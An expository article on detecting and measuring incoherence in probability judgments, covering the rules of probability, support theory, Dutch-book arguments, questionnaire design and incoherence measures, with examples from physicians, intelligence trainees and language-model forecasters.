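# Coherence checks and the reconciliation of incoherent probability judgments

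## What makes a set of probabilities incoherent, and how wording does it

A probability judgment is a number that a person gives for how likely an event is, usually based on experience and partial evidence. Doctors give such numbers for diagnoses, engineers for equipment failures, and forecasters for elections and wars. A set of these judgments is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, and incoherent otherwise. People, including experts, often give incoherent sets and mostly don't notice, because the conflict shows only when someone compares the answers to related questions. A coherence check compares two or more probabilities that a rule connects. In reconciliation, the judge then rethinks the conflicting numbers, or an analyst adjusts them by calculation, until the set is coherent.

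Suppose a judge gives a 20% probability that a particular flight will be cancelled and an 80% probability that it won't. The judge also gives 12% to cancellation for weather, 10% to cancellation for a technical fault and 8% to cancellation for any other reason. The airline records a single reason for each cancellation, so these three cases cover every way the flight can be cancelled, and no two can occur together. Their probabilities should therefore add up to 20%, but they add up to 30%.

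### The rules

Coherence checks rely mostly on four rules. In these rules, P(A) is the probability of A, and P(B given A) is the probability of B assuming A is true.

1. Complements sum to one: P(A) + P(not A) = 1. A forecaster who gives rain tomorrow 30% must give a dry day 70%.
2. Exclusive parts sum to the whole. If a city has two teams in a league, with a 15% and a 10% chance of the title, then the title goes to the city with a probability of 25%.
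3. A part cannot exceed its whole. A flood in June cannot be more probable than a flood at some time this year.
4. The probability that several claims are all true is a product: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and so on for longer series. If a project has an 80% chance of a permit, a 50% chance of funding given the permit, and a 50% chance of finishing on time given both, then all three happen with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%.

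A series of the fourth kind is a premise chain, and many arguments about catastrophic risk from AI take that form. The first two rules also imply that the probabilities in a partition, which divides all the possibilities into mutually exclusive cases, must sum to 100%. The judge's three parts and the complement form a partition, but their probabilities sum to 110%.

So the judge follows the first and third rules but breaks the second by 10 percentage points. The size of this gap is the simplest of several numerical measures of incoherence. Any two of the five numbers are consistent with each other, and the incoherence appears only when more of them are taken together. We cannot tell from the broken rule which number to change. The 20% may be too low, the parts may be too high, or both.

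Even people who often deal with multi-step outcomes have trouble with the product rule. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, surveyed 215 physicians in three groups, one of which was made up of 84 lung specialists. The specialists estimated the probability that a biopsy of a nodule in a patient's lung would reveal cancer, which requires that the nodule be cancerous and that the biopsy detect the cancer. Since no probability can exceed one, the product of the two steps' probabilities cannot exceed either of them. Yet 73 of the 84 gave an overall probability at or above that of at least one step (a tie counted only if they rated the other step as less than certain), and on average they put it 19.8 points above the product of their own two numbers. Ignorance about lung nodules cannot explain this, because the comparison uses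 each physician's own estimates. Across all three groups, 78.1% made the error, and one of the 215 physicians gave the exact product.

That count can also miss errors, because it checks only whether the combination was rated more probable than a step. Arkes and colleagues point out that it would not include a physician who gave each step 70% and the combination 69%, though the product rule gives 49%.

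### Support theory

The judge gave the pieces a total of 30 and the whole only 20, which is the typical direction of error. Psychologists call this pattern subadditivity, meaning that the judged probability of a whole is smaller than the sum of the judged probabilities of its exclusive parts. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered the best-known explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Homicide" is a packed description, and "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" is an unpacked description of the same event. A person may well judge the event more probable when it is unpacked.

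The formal version is short. As Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, state it, every description A has some support s(A), the strength of the evidence that the judge sees for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is its share of the support:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Swap A and B and the two answers add up to one, whatever the supports are. Complements therefore come out right on this theory. The trouble enters with a second assumption, about what happens to support when a description becomes more detailed. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give it in the form that includes Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky's 1997 extension of the theory. If A1 and A2 are exclusive and together make up A, then

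s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

The first step up comes from listing the parts inside one question, the second from asking about each part on its own.

Suppose, to fit the running example, that the packed event has support 20 and its complement 80, which yields 20%. Suppose also that the three parts, each considered alone, have support 12, 10 and 8, which add up to 30. A single question that lists all three ("cancelled for weather, a technical fault or any other reason") then has support between 20 and 30, so the answer should fall between 20% (20/100) and about 27% (30/110). Separate questions can raise the total further, because each one packs up the alternatives. The opposite of "cancelled for weather" combines the flight's departure with the two other kinds of cancellation. The separate supports for these add up to 80 + 10 + 8 = 98, but a judge who answers 12% has given the combined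 alternative only 88.

The total can get large when there are more possibilities. Suppose four possibilities have equal support, and the judge compares each one with the other three packed into a single alternative. If the packed alternative gets half the support its three members would have separately, each possibility gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the four probabilities add up to 160%.

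Physicians have produced totals of about that size. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack. Each physician, by random assignment, judged one of four prognoses:

| Prognosis | Average judgment |
|---|---|
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
| Survives admission, dies within a year | 26% |
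| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The 95% confidence interval for the total ran from 134% to 194%. An obvious rival explanation is that people inflate whatever the question asks about. To test it, Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same patient to 149 medical students in Toronto and asked half of them for the probability that he would survive the hospital stay and the other half for the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. If the students had inflated the outcome in the question, this sum too would have come out well above 100%. (The result is usual for pairs of alternatives, though Brenner and Koehler refer to several papers that complicate it.)

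No single physician in Tel Aviv gave all four numbers, so the 164% is a total for the group. But even when one person answers every question, the probabilities usually don't add up to 100%. Koehler and colleagues asked 115 students and staff at Stanford to judge how likely a student was to have majored in each of four social sciences, given one course the student had taken. Every participant judged all four majors for every course, and the researchers mixed up the questions to avoid openly hinting that the answers should add up. Only 7 of the 115 had totals of 100% or less.

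In the same experiment, totals were higher when the course was one that fits any social scientist, such as statistics, than when it was French literature or modern physics. Evidence that fits every candidate increases the support for all of them, and people raise all the probabilities, even though the rules allow one to rise only if another falls. In another of these experiments, participants judged the guilt of five murder suspects, and the total went up when they read material that implicated each suspect more strongly, so learning more about a case can make a judge less coherent.

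Koehler and colleagues describe two ways unpacking can add support. A list may remind judges of possibilities they had overlooked, or make possibilities they already had in mind more vivid. The heart attack study probably shows the second effect, because physicians don't need reminding that a patient might live between one and ten years.

### Noise, and lists that lower a judgment

Wording may not be the only cause. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) derives both patterns, parts that sum to more than the whole and complements that sum to one, from random error in recall. In a simple version, a judge estimates a probability by counting remembered cases and misreads each case with probability d. An event with true frequency p then gets an average estimate of p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d. The errors cancel for an event and its complement, but they add up for n exclusive parts, whose sum exceeds the estimate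 for the whole by (n − 1)d. With three parts and a misreading rate of 5%, the gap is 10 points, the same as in the running example.

Noise of this sort cannot easily explain why two single questions about the same event get different answers. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* describes an experiment in which Rottenstreich and Tversky found such a difference. One group judged the probability that a criminal trial would not end in a guilty verdict. Another group judged the probability of either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury, which is the same event, and gave a higher median answer. Both mechanisms probably contribute to incoherence, and a total above 100% is not enough to distinguish them.

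Listing examples can also lower a judgment or leave it unchanged. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that typical examples made no difference and atypical ones lowered the answer. People gave death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" a lower probability than death from "a disease", apparently because the atypical examples kept more common ones from coming to mind. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which added detail often made an event seem less likely, which they attribute to the extra effort of understanding a complicated description. These results count against the first step in the support inequality, which concerns lists inside a single question. They do not affect the second step, which concerns the sum of separately judged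 parts, and the error in the running example is in that sum.

### The sure loss

Differences of this kind affect decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with fever and headache to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a CAT scan of her head. All the students were told that many diagnoses were possible. When the description named only sinusitis, which does not normally call for a scan, 20% said they would order one, compared with 32% when it also named four other conditions.

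Another argument that incoherence is a defect applies to any subject. It treats a probability as a fair price, so someone who gives an event 20% should be willing to buy or sell, for 20, a ticket that pays 100 if the event happens. The judge in the running example should then be willing to buy a ticket on each of the three parts, for 12, 10 and 8, and sell one ticket on the whole event for 20.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
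|---|---|---|
| Pays for the three part tickets | −30 | −30 |
| Receives for the ticket on the whole | +20 | +20 |
| Collects on the part that occurs | +100 | 0 |
| Pays out on the whole | −100 | 0 |
| Result | −10 | −10 |

The judge accepted every trade at a price that the judge considered fair, yet loses 10 per 100 staked whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of trades a Dutch book. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayesian epistemology, gives a smaller example, in which an agent believes a statement and its negation each to degree 0.51 and so pays $1.02 for a pair of bets that returns exactly $1. Coherent prices rule out Dutch books because, by the judge's own probabilities, every combination of trades at those prices has an expected gain of zero, while a combination that lost money in every case would have a negative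 expected gain.

Philosophers still disagree about how much this proves and whether a sound version of the argument exists. Frank Ramsey, with whom it is usually associated, mentioned the point only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's separate article on the subject, and what he meant to show is also disputed. A judge can avoid the loss by declining to bet, or by insisting on buying below the stated probabilities and selling above them. The argument seems stronger if the loss is treated as a sign of inconsistency. Together the three part tickets pay the same as the ticket on the whole in every case, so the judge has put two prices, 30 and 20, on the same thing, which is a mistake whether or not anyone bets.

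### Coherent and wrong

An incoherent set of probabilities must contain an error, but a coherent set can also be wrong, because the four rules only test whether the probabilities are consistent with one another. Suppose a second judge gives the flight's cancellation 90%, its complement 10%, and the three reasons 50%, 30% and 10%. These probabilities satisfy every rule, so no combination of bets at these prices would guarantee a loss. But if the airline cancels one such flight in five, the second judge is badly wrong, while the first judge, though incoherent, has the main figure right. Replacing an incoherent set with the nearest coherent one does always lower its total Brier score (the squared difference between each probability and its outcome, coded 0 or 1, summed over the set), provided that "nearest" is defined by squared distance.

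For the heart attack patient, all four groups in Tel Aviv gave probabilities above the frequencies in the medical literature, including the group that put the probability of death in hospital at 14%. In Toronto, the students' two average probabilities were almost perfectly coherent, and they put the probability of death in hospital at 21%.

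## Choosing questions that can expose an inconsistency

Asking once how likely the flight is to be cancelled can give an analyst an estimate of 20%, but it can't reveal an inconsistency, because any single number between 0% and 100% is coherent on its own. A coherence check needs redundant questions, whose answers the rules of probability restrict once the judge has answered the first one. It doesn't need many of them. Olson and Karvetski (2013), in *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting*, measured coherence by adding two judgments to each question of interest.

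The judge also has to answer the redundant questions independently. A judge who says 20% for cancellation and then subtracts from 100 to get the complement will produce a total of 100% whatever the first answer was, so the comparison tests only subtraction. A parts check cannot fail if the judge got the whole by adding up the parts, and a product check cannot fail if the judge multiplied. Calculating like this is sensible when the aim is a coherent final answer, but it removes the evidence an analyst needs to find inconsistencies.

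### What each check can detect

| Check | Questions about the flight | The answers are consistent if |
|---|---|---|
| Event and complement | Cancellation; no cancellation | they add up to 100% |
| Whole and parts | Cancellation; cancellation for each of the three reasons | the parts add up to the whole |
| Nested events | Cancellation for weather; cancellation for any reason | the first is no higher than the second |
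| Two partitions | A list that divides cancellations by reason; a list that divides departures by punctuality | cancellation gets the same total in both |
| Joint and conditional | A storm; cancellation given a storm; a storm and a cancellation | the third is the product of the first two |

Questions about nested events are easy to write, since a narrower description or a longer time window is enough to make a pair. But a judge can also pass them easily. The judge who gave cancellation 20% and cancellation due to weather 12% would have passed with any figure up to 20% for weather.

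*Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences in Heuristics and Biases* describes a ready-made questionnaire that relies heavily on nested events. Participants rate their chances of experiencing ten events, such as dying in a terrorist attack, first within one year and then within five. They can score up to 20 points: ten for rating the one-year versions no more likely than the five-year versions, six for rating narrower events no more likely than broader ones, and four for giving complements that add up to exactly 100%. Someone who answers 50% to all twenty questions gets full marks, because ties are allowed and two complements at 50% add up to 100%. A questionnaire should therefore include at least one check that a constant answer fails, such as comparing a whole with the sum of its parts. If someone gives 50% for cancellation and 50%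 for each of three reasons, the reasons add up to 150%, which is 100 points more than the figure for cancellation.

The parts check also tests the kind of judgment people most often get wrong. Since the gap should widen with the number of parts, splitting cancellation into six reasons should expose more inconsistency than splitting it into two. But adding reasons lengthens the questionnaire and increases the risk that some of them overlap.

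A careful judge can pass the parts check by making every list add up to 100%, but asking the judge to divide the same possibilities in two different ways can still expose an inconsistency. For example, a judge might first assign 70% to departure, 12% to cancellation because of weather, 10% to cancellation because of a technical fault and 8% to cancellation for any other reason. Given a different list later, the same judge might assign 60% to on-time departure, 20% to late departure and 20% to cancellation. Each list totals 100%, but the probability of cancellation is 30% in the first and 20% in the second.

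Some evidence suggests that lists influence people in this way. Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count*, found that people typically judge a conditional probability by dividing the possibilities into interchangeable cases, dropping those that the given information rules out, and counting what remains. Their participants' answers changed when the researchers grouped the events differently. In the flight example, a judge who first treated the listed cases as equally likely would start with a cancellation probability of three in four on the list with three reasons, and one in three on the list with two kinds of departure. Knowledge about flights would then lead the judge to lower both numbers, though perhaps not to the same value.

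The joint and conditional check requires three answers, and it depends on people judging the conditional probability separately instead of dividing one of their other answers by the other. They seem to do so. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, showed people brief scenes made up of shapes and asked them for the relevant probabilities. The ratio of the joint probability to the probability of the condition predicted people's direct conditional estimates poorly, and the direct estimates were closer to the truth than the ratio.

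The joint question can even be left out. If the judge gives a storm 30% and cancellation given a storm 85%, the probability of both must be 25.5%, which is more than the 20% the judge gave for cancellation from any cause. None of these questions obviously repeats another, so the judge is less likely to notice the connection and adjust an answer to fit.

### Why complement questions miss so much

A complement question is cheap to add, but it finds little. The judge in the running example passes it with a perfect total, 20% plus 80%, and fails the parts check by 10 points. Under support theory complements add up whatever the supports are, so a change of wording can leave no trace in the total. Suppose that both questions spell out the three reasons for cancellation, and that this raises the support for cancellation from 20 to 30:

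P(cancellation) = 30 / (30 + 80) = 27%

P(no cancellation) = 80 / (30 + 80) = 73%

The wording moved each answer by seven points and left the total at 100%. The total would still be 100% if the wording had moved them by fifty points, because a complement check can't detect a distortion that raises one probability by exactly as much as it lowers the other.

According to *Surprisingly Rational*, the average total is also 100%, but individual totals vary around it. A judge whose two answers add up to 104% may therefore reflect only ordinary noise, and a group average of 100% may include many people whose own totals were well above or below it.

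Asking for a number may itself help people pass a coherence check. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty*, suggests that a request for numbers makes people more concerned about accuracy and reminds them that formal rules apply. They then try to follow the rules as they understand them, whether or not they know how to use them. If so, a total of 100% is weak evidence about how certain each outcome seems to the judge.

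### Complements that do not sum to one

Some researchers have nevertheless found that people's probabilities for an event and its complement add up, on average, to something other than 100%, usually less. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues credit Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) with documenting totals below 100%, and report totals both above and below 100% in their own experiments. They infer that people do not treat an event and its complement symmetrically.

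Ignorance is one plausible reason for a total below 100%. Someone who knows little about two lakes may see little reason to think the first is deeper and give that a probability of 40%, then give the second lake 40% for the same reason. Neither the original version of support theory nor the simple recall model can explain an average total below 100%.

Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, concludes that most studies have found totals below 100%, citing seven papers in support and three as exceptions. Macchi and colleagues are among the seven, as are Williams and Mandel (2007), in *Do Evaluation Frames Improve the Quality of Conditional Probability Judgment?*. Two more are Mandel's own: *Are Risk Assessments of a Terrorist Attack Coherent?* (2005), and *Violations of Coherence in Subjective Probability* (2008), where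 the result comes from the fifth and sixth experiments. (The vocabulary is a trap here. Mandel calls a total below 100% subadditive, while most papers since support theory call it superadditive.)

Mandel's 2015 experiment shows how such totals can arise. Mandel gave 43 trainee intelligence analysts at a Canadian military school eight problems, each about a "mystery person" who belonged to either group A or group B, two groups of equal size. The trainees learned how common a trait was in each group and whether the person had it, then gave the probability that the person belonged to A and the probability that the person belonged to B. Before any instruction, the two probabilities added up to 91% on average.

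Mandel chose the problems to test whether people who are asked how likely someone with a trait is to belong to a group would instead report how likely a member of the group is to have the trait. In one problem, the mystery person had a trait found in 42% of group A and 2% of group B. The correct answers are 95% and 5%, but a trainee who made the mistake would answer 42% and 2%, which total 44% instead of 100%. In another problem, the trait's frequencies were 98% and 58%, so the same mistake would produce a total of 156%.

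The results fit only half the prediction. Totals averaged 83% on the problems where the confusion should make them too low, and 99% where it should make them too high. A general tendency towards low totals, on top of the confusion, would explain both figures.

Even so, more than half the trainees were consistently additive across the eight problems before instruction. Some additive answers mean very little, because a judge who has no idea can answer 50% to both questions. Three trainees did so on at least five of the eight problems, and Mandel left them out when counting who was consistently additive. In one of the 2005 experiments, a "don't know" option greatly reduced fifty-fifty answers, so it is useful in any questionnaire that relies on complements.

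After giving the two probabilities, the trainees also had to circle the group they thought the person belonged to. Before instruction, 47% of them at least once circled the group they had just rated less probable. A choice question like this involves no arithmetic, and it can reveal a conflict in someone whose two probabilities add up correctly.

It is still unsettled how often people's probabilities for an event and its complement fail to add up to 100%. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* lists such failures among the classic errors of judgment but treats their robustness across methods as unproven, and the Toronto students' judgments of a heart attack patient's chances of survival and death added up to 99% on average. A complement check is still worth including in a questionnaire because a failure exposes an error, but it shouldn't be the only check, since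 passing it doesn't rule out most errors.

### Order, spacing and repeats

Mandel thinks so many trainees were consistent partly because they answered the two questions one after the other. In the 2005 paper, and in Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, people's probabilities for an event and its complement were less likely to add up to 100% when unrelated items separated the two questions. Asking the questions consecutively will therefore make judges look more coherent than they would if the questions were separated.

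Related questions can also be asked too far apart. A judge who on Monday puts the chance of cancellation at 20%, and on Thursday puts the chance of departure at 60%, may have seen the weather forecast in between, and changing one's mind in response to news is not incoherent. It is safer to ask all the questions in one session, with unrelated ones between them, or to give the judge the same written information both times.

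The order of the questions is harder to get right. A judge who sees the parts first can add them up, and the list may bring to mind possibilities the judge would have overlooked when thinking about the whole. A judge who starts with the whole estimates it without that influence, but may then lower the parts to make them add up to it. If only one order is possible, asking about the whole first keeps the parts from influencing the estimate that usually matters most. With enough judges, an analyst can use each order with half of them and see whether the gap between the whole and the sum of the parts changes.

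It also helps to ask a few questions twice in identical words, because both people and machines vary from one answer to the next. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) applies this control to AI models. One of them, Jev, gave probabilities for a question and its negation that added up to 105.4% on average. Its answers to identical requests differed by an average of only 1.2 points, which is too little to explain the excess. In 31 of 480 pairs, Jev answered "yes" to both the question and its negation, and in one pair it answered "no" to both.

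A second model in *Beyond Calibration*, Qwen3.8-27B, broke the rule in opposite directions depending on how the researchers obtained its probabilities. The probabilities it wrote out summed to an average of 105.4% per pair, while those the researchers read from the first token of its answer (a token is a word or part of a word) summed to an average of 73.6%. A complement check on a model therefore partly tests the method of reading its answers. Repeating questions is harder with people, who may remember their first answers.

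### The "anything else" category and the other side of the question

A parts check works only if the parts cover the whole and don't overlap. If the airline could record two reasons for one cancellation, the judge's 12%, 10% and 8% would add up to 30% but could still be consistent with 20% for the whole. An analyst who overlooked this would report an error that the judge hadn't made. Time limits cause a similar problem when one question refers to a particular flight and another to any flight that day.

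Most lists need a final item such as "any other reason", whose meaning depends on the items before it. It includes strikes if the list names only "weather" and "a technical fault", but not if the list also names "a strike". When the final item appears in a question of its own, the wording has to spell out the exclusions, as in "for any reason except weather or a technical fault".

A catch-all is also a packed description, so judges may give it too little probability. *Medicine in words and numbers* reports a test of this with three medical cases. Some participants chose probabilities for a short list of diagnosis A, diagnosis B and "other". The rest saw a longer list that unpacked "other" into separate possibilities. The probabilities added up to more than 100% with both lists, and the excess was larger with the long one. This held whether participants answered on a scale of words, numbers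 or both.

The design is worth copying because it contains several checks at once. The probabilities in each list should add up to 100%. A and B should have the same probabilities in both lists, and the probability of "other" on the short list should equal the total for everything that replaced it on the long one.

Analysts also have to decide whether to unpack only the event in the question or its alternative as well. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect to unpacking the event: in the experiments in *Support Theory*, it lowered the event's judged probability. For the flight, let the list of reasons raise the support for cancellation from 20 to 30 as before, and let "departs on time or departs late" raise the support for departure from 80 to 100:

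| What the question lists in detail | Support for cancellation | Support for departure | Judged probability of cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Cancellation only | 30 | 80 | 27% |
| Departure only | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Both sides | 30 | 100 | 23% |

To find out whether wording affects the answers, the analyst should compare the two one-sided versions, which differ here by more than ten points. For an estimate that will be used, unpacking both sides seems fairer, since both then have a list. The wording may still favor one side, because one list may be longer or more vivid than the other, and a list of odd examples can lower the judged probability.

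The complement check can also expose an inconsistency when only one of the two questions lists specific causes. If one question asks about cancellation "for weather, a technical fault or any other reason" and the other asks simply about departure, the answers on these figures will be 27% and 80%. They add up to 107% because the support for cancellation is no longer the same in both questions.

An analyst can also ask for a frequency, as in "How many of 100 flights like this one will the airline cancel?" *Support Theory* reports experiments in which the sum of the parts exceeded the whole by less when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. Frequency questions may therefore produce more coherent answers, but an analyst who is looking for inconsistencies will probably find more of them by asking for probabilities.

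### One judge or several groups

The surest way to stop judges from working out one answer from another is to give each version of a question to a different group. If judges are assigned at random and the average probability of cancellation is 20% in one group and 27% in the other, either the wording affected the answers or the groups differed by chance. A difference of this size is less likely to be due to chance in a larger sample.

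This does not show that any particular judge is incoherent, because each judge gave only one number, and a single number breaks no rule. The seven-point difference might mean that the longer wording adds seven points for everybody, or seventy points for one person in ten and none for the rest. A difference of zero is just as ambiguous, since the wording may have raised some answers and lowered others. The comparison also does not show which average is closer to the truth.

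Some apparent conflicts between groups come from how the judgments are averaged. If every judge's parts add up to that judge's whole, the mean parts add up to the mean whole, but the median parts may not add up to the median whole. For example, suppose three coherent judges assess an event with two parts. The first gives the parts 25% and 5%, the second 5% and 25%, and the third 5% and 5%. The median for each part is 5%, so the medians add up to 10%, but the median for the whole is 30%.

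Even with means, multiplying a group's probabilities can suggest an inconsistency that no judge has, which matters for chains of premises. One judge gives a first claim 90%, and a second claim 90% if the first is true, so both together get 81%. A more sceptical judge gives 10% and 10%, so both together get 1%. Both judges are coherent, but their mean for the two claims together is 41%, while their mean for each step is 50%, which multiplies out to 25%. An analyst who asked one group about the steps and another about the combination could therefore find a gap of 16 points even if every judge was coherent.

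Small panels also make inconsistencies harder to detect. If experts' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and each version goes to ten experts, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about nine points, so an effect of seven points would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. With so few experts, it is better for each one to answer both versions, placed well apart in the questionnaire and in an order that varies from expert to expert. The analyst can then also show experts where their own answers conflict.

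## Measuring the size of an inconsistency

Most judges fail at least one check, so learning that a set of answers is incoherent isn't very informative. A total of 101% may not matter, while a total of 160% probably does. An analyst needs a measure of size to compare judges, or to decide which conflict to take back to a judge first. Several measures exist, and they can rank the same two conflicts in opposite orders.

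### Four measures on one example

The additive gap, the sum of the parts minus the whole, is 10 points in the running example. The sign is worth keeping because it shows whether the parts add up to too much or too little. Dividing the sum by the whole gives a ratio of 30/20, or 1.5.

The gap and the ratio each cover one rule at a time, but a judge who answers twenty related questions may break several rules at once. The distance to the nearest coherent set covers all the answers together. One version measures this distance by the largest change to any single answer. Suppose the judge lowers each of the three parts by 2.5 points, raises the whole by 2.5 and lowers the complement by 2.5. The answers are now coherent, because the parts (9.5%, 7.5% and 5.5%) add up to the whole (22.5%), and the whole and the complement (77.5%) add up to 100%. The distance is 2.5 points, since smaller changes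 to the whole and its parts could not close the 10-point gap.

The distance can also be measured by adding up the changes, which gives a minimum of 10 points, all taken off the parts. Another version takes the square root of the summed squares, and its minimum is about 5.3. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) applies the same idea, the smallest change that restores consistency, to collections of statements with probabilities attached.

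The fourth measure is the guaranteed betting loss relative to the stakes. The trades described earlier cost the judge 10 whatever happened, but an opponent who doubled every trade would have made 20, so the loss must be compared with the amount staked. Those trades involved four tickets that each pay 100, one for each part and one for the whole, for a total stake of 400. The judge therefore lost 2.5 per 100 staked.

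Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divide the loss by the amount one side stakes. The judge pays 30 for the part tickets and, after selling the ticket on the whole for 20, must add 80 to cover a payout of 100. The judge therefore stakes 110 in total, and the opponent stakes 290.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Additive gap | 30 − 20 | 10 points |
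| Ratio | 30 / 20 | 1.5 |
| Distance to the nearest coherent set | Largest change to any one answer | 2.5 points |
| Sure loss per 100 of total stake | 10 / 400 | 2.5 |
| Sure loss per 100 that the judge puts up | 10 / 110 | 9.1 |
| Sure loss per 100 that the opponent puts up | 10 / 290 | 3.4 |

The figure of 2.5 appears twice because the distance from coherence sets the most that the opponent can guarantee. Coherent prices allow no sure profit. If each of the judge's prices is within 2.5 of the matching price in a coherent set, no ticket gives the opponent an advantage of more than 2.5 per 100, so the opponent can't guarantee more than 2.5 per 100 of total stake. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof that the best trades always reach this limit, and credits the result to earlier work, including *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and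 Finger, 2015).

The choice of divisor can change the ranking. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, compare two bookmakers who each price three exclusive outcomes at a total of 150%, an additive gap of 50 points. The first gives every outcome 50%. An opponent who sells this bookmaker a ticket on each outcome receives 150, puts up another 150 to cover all three tickets, and pays out 100, for a sure profit of 33% on the money put up. The second bookmaker gives the outcomes 60%, 70% and 20%. Here the opponent does better by selling tickets on only the first two outcomes. These bring in 130 and pay out at most 100, so the opponent puts up 70 and makes at least 30, a sure profit of at least 43%.

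The distance also depends on the length of the list. If the judge had split the same 30% among six reasons instead of three, the gap would still be 10 points, but the correction could be spread over seven answers and the distance would fall to 1.4 points. Distances are therefore hard to compare between questionnaires with different structures.

De Bona and Finger conclude that no measure can meet three natural requirements at once: that it is zero only for consistent sets, that it ignores statements which play no part in any conflict, and that it changes smoothly as the probabilities change. In philosophy, *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares the candidates and argues for one of the betting measures and a corresponding distance measure. For a small set of questions, the gap and the ratio are easier to explain to a judge, and the distance is a more useful summary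 of the whole set.

### Small probabilities

Suppose a judge gives an airline a 0.1% chance of going bankrupt this year, but gives 1% when the question is worded differently. The gap is only 0.9 percentage points, less than a tenth of the gap in the running example, but the second answer is ten times the first. An insurer who priced a policy at its expected payout would therefore charge ten times as much using the second answer. The same gap between 50% and 50.9% would raise the price by less than 2%.

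The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on whether the analyst compares the probabilities that an event will happen or that it won't. The judge's two answers imply a 99.9% or 99% chance that the airline will survive, and the ratio of those is about 1.01.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a betting measure that treats both sides alike and gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. Instead of limiting the opponent's total stake, they let the prices move as the opponent trades. An opponent who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where either amount may be negative. The score is the largest total profit that the opponent can guarantee across all the questions. For two answers p and q about the same event, it works out as

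score = −2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

For an event and its complement, the formula uses one minus the second answer in place of q.

| Two answers about one event | Gap | Ratio | Distance | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 10 points | 1.5 | 5 points | 0.0135 |
| 50% and 50.9% | 0.9 points | 1.02 | 0.45 points | 0.00008 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.9 points | 10 | 0.45 points | 0.0047 |

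The gap and the distance are the same in the last two rows. The logarithmic score is nearly 60 times higher for the bankruptcy answers, but still well below the score for 20% and 30%. An analyst who studies rare events should therefore also report the ratio, since a tenfold disagreement can look minor on every other measure in the table.

### Separating inconsistency from noise

Nobody's answers are perfectly stable. Paleka and colleagues point out that an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next is not worthless, even though the two answers are strictly inconsistent. An analyst has to decide how much disagreement to attribute to rounding and chance.

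Rounding is the easier of the two to allow for. If the judge rounds to whole percentages, each answer can be off by half a point, so four answers can produce a gap of up to 2 points. With the distance measure, the allowance is half a point however many questions there are, because rounding moves no answer further than that. Many people round to the nearest 5%, which raises the allowance to 2.5 points. That equals the distance in the running example, but the judge can't have rounded every answer this way, because 12% and 8% are not multiples of five. If the judge rounded the 20% and the 10% to the nearest five, and the 12% and the 8% to whole numbers, rounding could explain at most 6 of the 10 points.

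Asking the same questions repeatedly shows how much the answers vary by chance. Suppose that each of the judge's answers varies independently between occasions, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A gap calculated from four answers then has a standard deviation of 6 points, so a single gap of 10 is weak evidence of a systematic inconsistency. If the judge answers all four questions on four occasions, the average gap has a standard deviation of 3 points, and an average of 10 would be very hard to attribute to chance.

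Averaging the answers, or the signed gaps, is better than averaging a measure that can't go below zero. A judge whose totals for an event and its complement are 95% one week and 105% the next has an average gap of zero but an average absolute gap of 5 points. But if people misread their own memories in the way *Surprisingly Rational* suggests, the probabilities they give the parts will still add up to more than the probability they give the whole, on average, however many times they repeat the judgments.

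Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the logarithmic score is at least 0.01, which is about the score for giving an event 50% and its complement 60%. By this standard, the judge in the running example fails on all five answers together, with a score of about 0.015, but passes on the two answers about bankruptcy. Their second test models the noise of a forecaster who runs a simulation 400 times for each question and reports how often the event occurred. At 50%, this forecaster's answers would have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A set of answers fails if its conflict is more than 2.58 standard deviations from what this forecaster would produce. They set the limits of the two tests to match on simple cases, so 50% and 59% for an event and its complement just pass. They chose 400 to set how strict the test is, not to estimate how noisy any real forecaster is.

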